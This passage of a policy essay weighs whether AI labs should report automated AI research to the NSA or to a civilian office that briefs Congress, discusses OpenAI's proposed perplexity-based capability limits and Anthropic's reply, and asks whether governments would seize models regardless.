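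Sharing this information with foreign institutes puts part of the lead at risk. An institute that knows which lab has automated its research could leak the lab's name to people who want to steal from it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, information about a rival does the most harm late in a race, when small leads matter most. Since OpenAI's network consists of democracies, it would reassure Britain or Japan more than China, whose reaction matters most to a race between states. The institutes could still develop measurement methods that China might later accept.

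### One report, two designs

Suppose a lab discovers on March 1 that its internal model now does most of its AI research. The lab has no plans to release the model.

If the lab reports to the NSA, the agency classifies the report and checks what it knows about hackers who are targeting the company. Within a day or two it can warn the lab of an intrusion, which no civilian office could do as quickly. The report then goes up to the president's advisers, probably through the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. Bessent has said that America can't pause. Meanwhile, the NSA's hackers ask to try the model. By April, officials might have asked the lab to slow down, as they did with cryptography, or offered it chips and electricity to stay ahead of China. Few people outside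 the executive branch could argue for either course. Rival labs would not have heard about the report and would continue at full speed, so the reporting lab would lose ground if it slowed down voluntarily.

Now suppose the lab reports to a civilian office that must inform Congress within two weeks. The office asks how many copies of the model are running, how many chips they use and how often people check their work. It asks the NSA whether anyone is attacking the lab but doesn't hand over the model. This takes longer than a direct call, and the NSA can guess that something important has happened. On March 15 the office briefs the relevant committees. Some members want limits, and others want to beat China. With that many people informed, newspapers could well report the story by April, and Beijing would read it.

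A leak at that moment might lead China to push its own labs harder. The other American labs, voters and the rest of Congress would also find out, and any of them could press for a common limit. Whether that helped would depend on the civilian office's powers. If it already had powers like those in the SAFE AI Act, it could order every American lab that same month to keep more people in charge of research. If it had only the right to know, the alarming news would have spread, but the president would still make the decision, as under the NSA design.

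The office would not be independent of the president either. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version of that bill let the secretary choose the official in charge without Senate confirmation. The duty to inform Congress would therefore do more to prevent a secret decision to race than the office's civilian status would.

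The lab could also split its report, telling the NSA only that it had something unusually valuable to protect and giving the civilian office the details of its research. The NSA could then look for intruders without learning how the model could help the agency's own operations. The NSA would probably ask the civilian office for more, but that office could refuse.

### Limits that labs would have to prove they were keeping

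In late 2026 the labs themselves began to discuss a use for visibility that would require rivals to see one another's progress. OpenAI had already suggested in *AI progress and recommendations* that labs agree on common standards and ways to reduce racing. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could rise over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one.

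They suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a new passage. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

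This measure suits an inspector, who can calculate it for an unreleased model using only a secret text and the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without learning anything about how to use the model in an attack. The test is also quick to repeat. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals show restraint only if they learn promptly of one another's progress, and a monthly figure from every lab would give them that information.

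Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research.

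A test of research or hacking ability would measure the danger more directly, but a security agency would also be far more interested in its results. The SAFE AI Act has the same measurement problem, since CAISI can't limit the growth of something it can't measure. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, and that under OpenAI's blueprint the labs would help develop that benchmark and supply the data.

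Kaplan's reply is still a small example of visibility being used to support restraint. Anthropic showed its rivals a measure of its progress within four days of their proposal, without going through any agency. But Anthropic produced the figures itself, and labs that had agreed to a binding limit would want someone else to check them.

### Whether agencies would take what they want anyway

Sceptics can reply that none of this will matter when a government wants a model badly enough. The Pentagon didn't need early notice to get access to frontier AI. In May 2026, before the order on reviews, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Within weeks of the June order, the White House had reportedly taken over the choice of trusted partners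 despite the order's terms. A president who feared losing a race could also use the Defense Production Act, regardless of what a Commerce Department office had promised the labs.

Leicht concedes that no design would hold against a government determined to take control, but he doesn't think most officials are that determined. In his view, many would rather not be responsible for every strange new risk from AI and step in only because somebody has to. Capable outside evaluators or a good civilian office would give them a reason to leave the job to someone else. He therefore recommends adopting many modest measures before the next shock, each making the next overreach a little less attractive.

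Several events of 2026 fit his account. Officials lifted the ban on Anthropic's models after 18 days and restored Britain's access to unreleased models after less than three weeks. They also left most of the September accord to the companies, which a government intent on taking everything would be unlikely to do. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits the sceptics' account better, since its officials had a clear aim and kept pursuing it in court.

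Leicht's reply is therefore more convincing about gradual drift than about an emergency. A president who believed that a lead of a few weeks would decide the century might override an office's rules within a day. Even then, the office's design could affect who else knew, because officials who took a model from a lab couldn't take back a briefing that Congress had already received.

In August, Leicht urged Congress to pass a bill quickly, even an imperfect one, because he expected power to concentrate while lawmakers waited for the midterm elections. He favored the FRONTIER Act, which then had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Congress didn't pass it, and by October the director of national intelligence was coordinating AI policy. In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that Obernolte was not formally on the revised version. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with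 a Republican backer.
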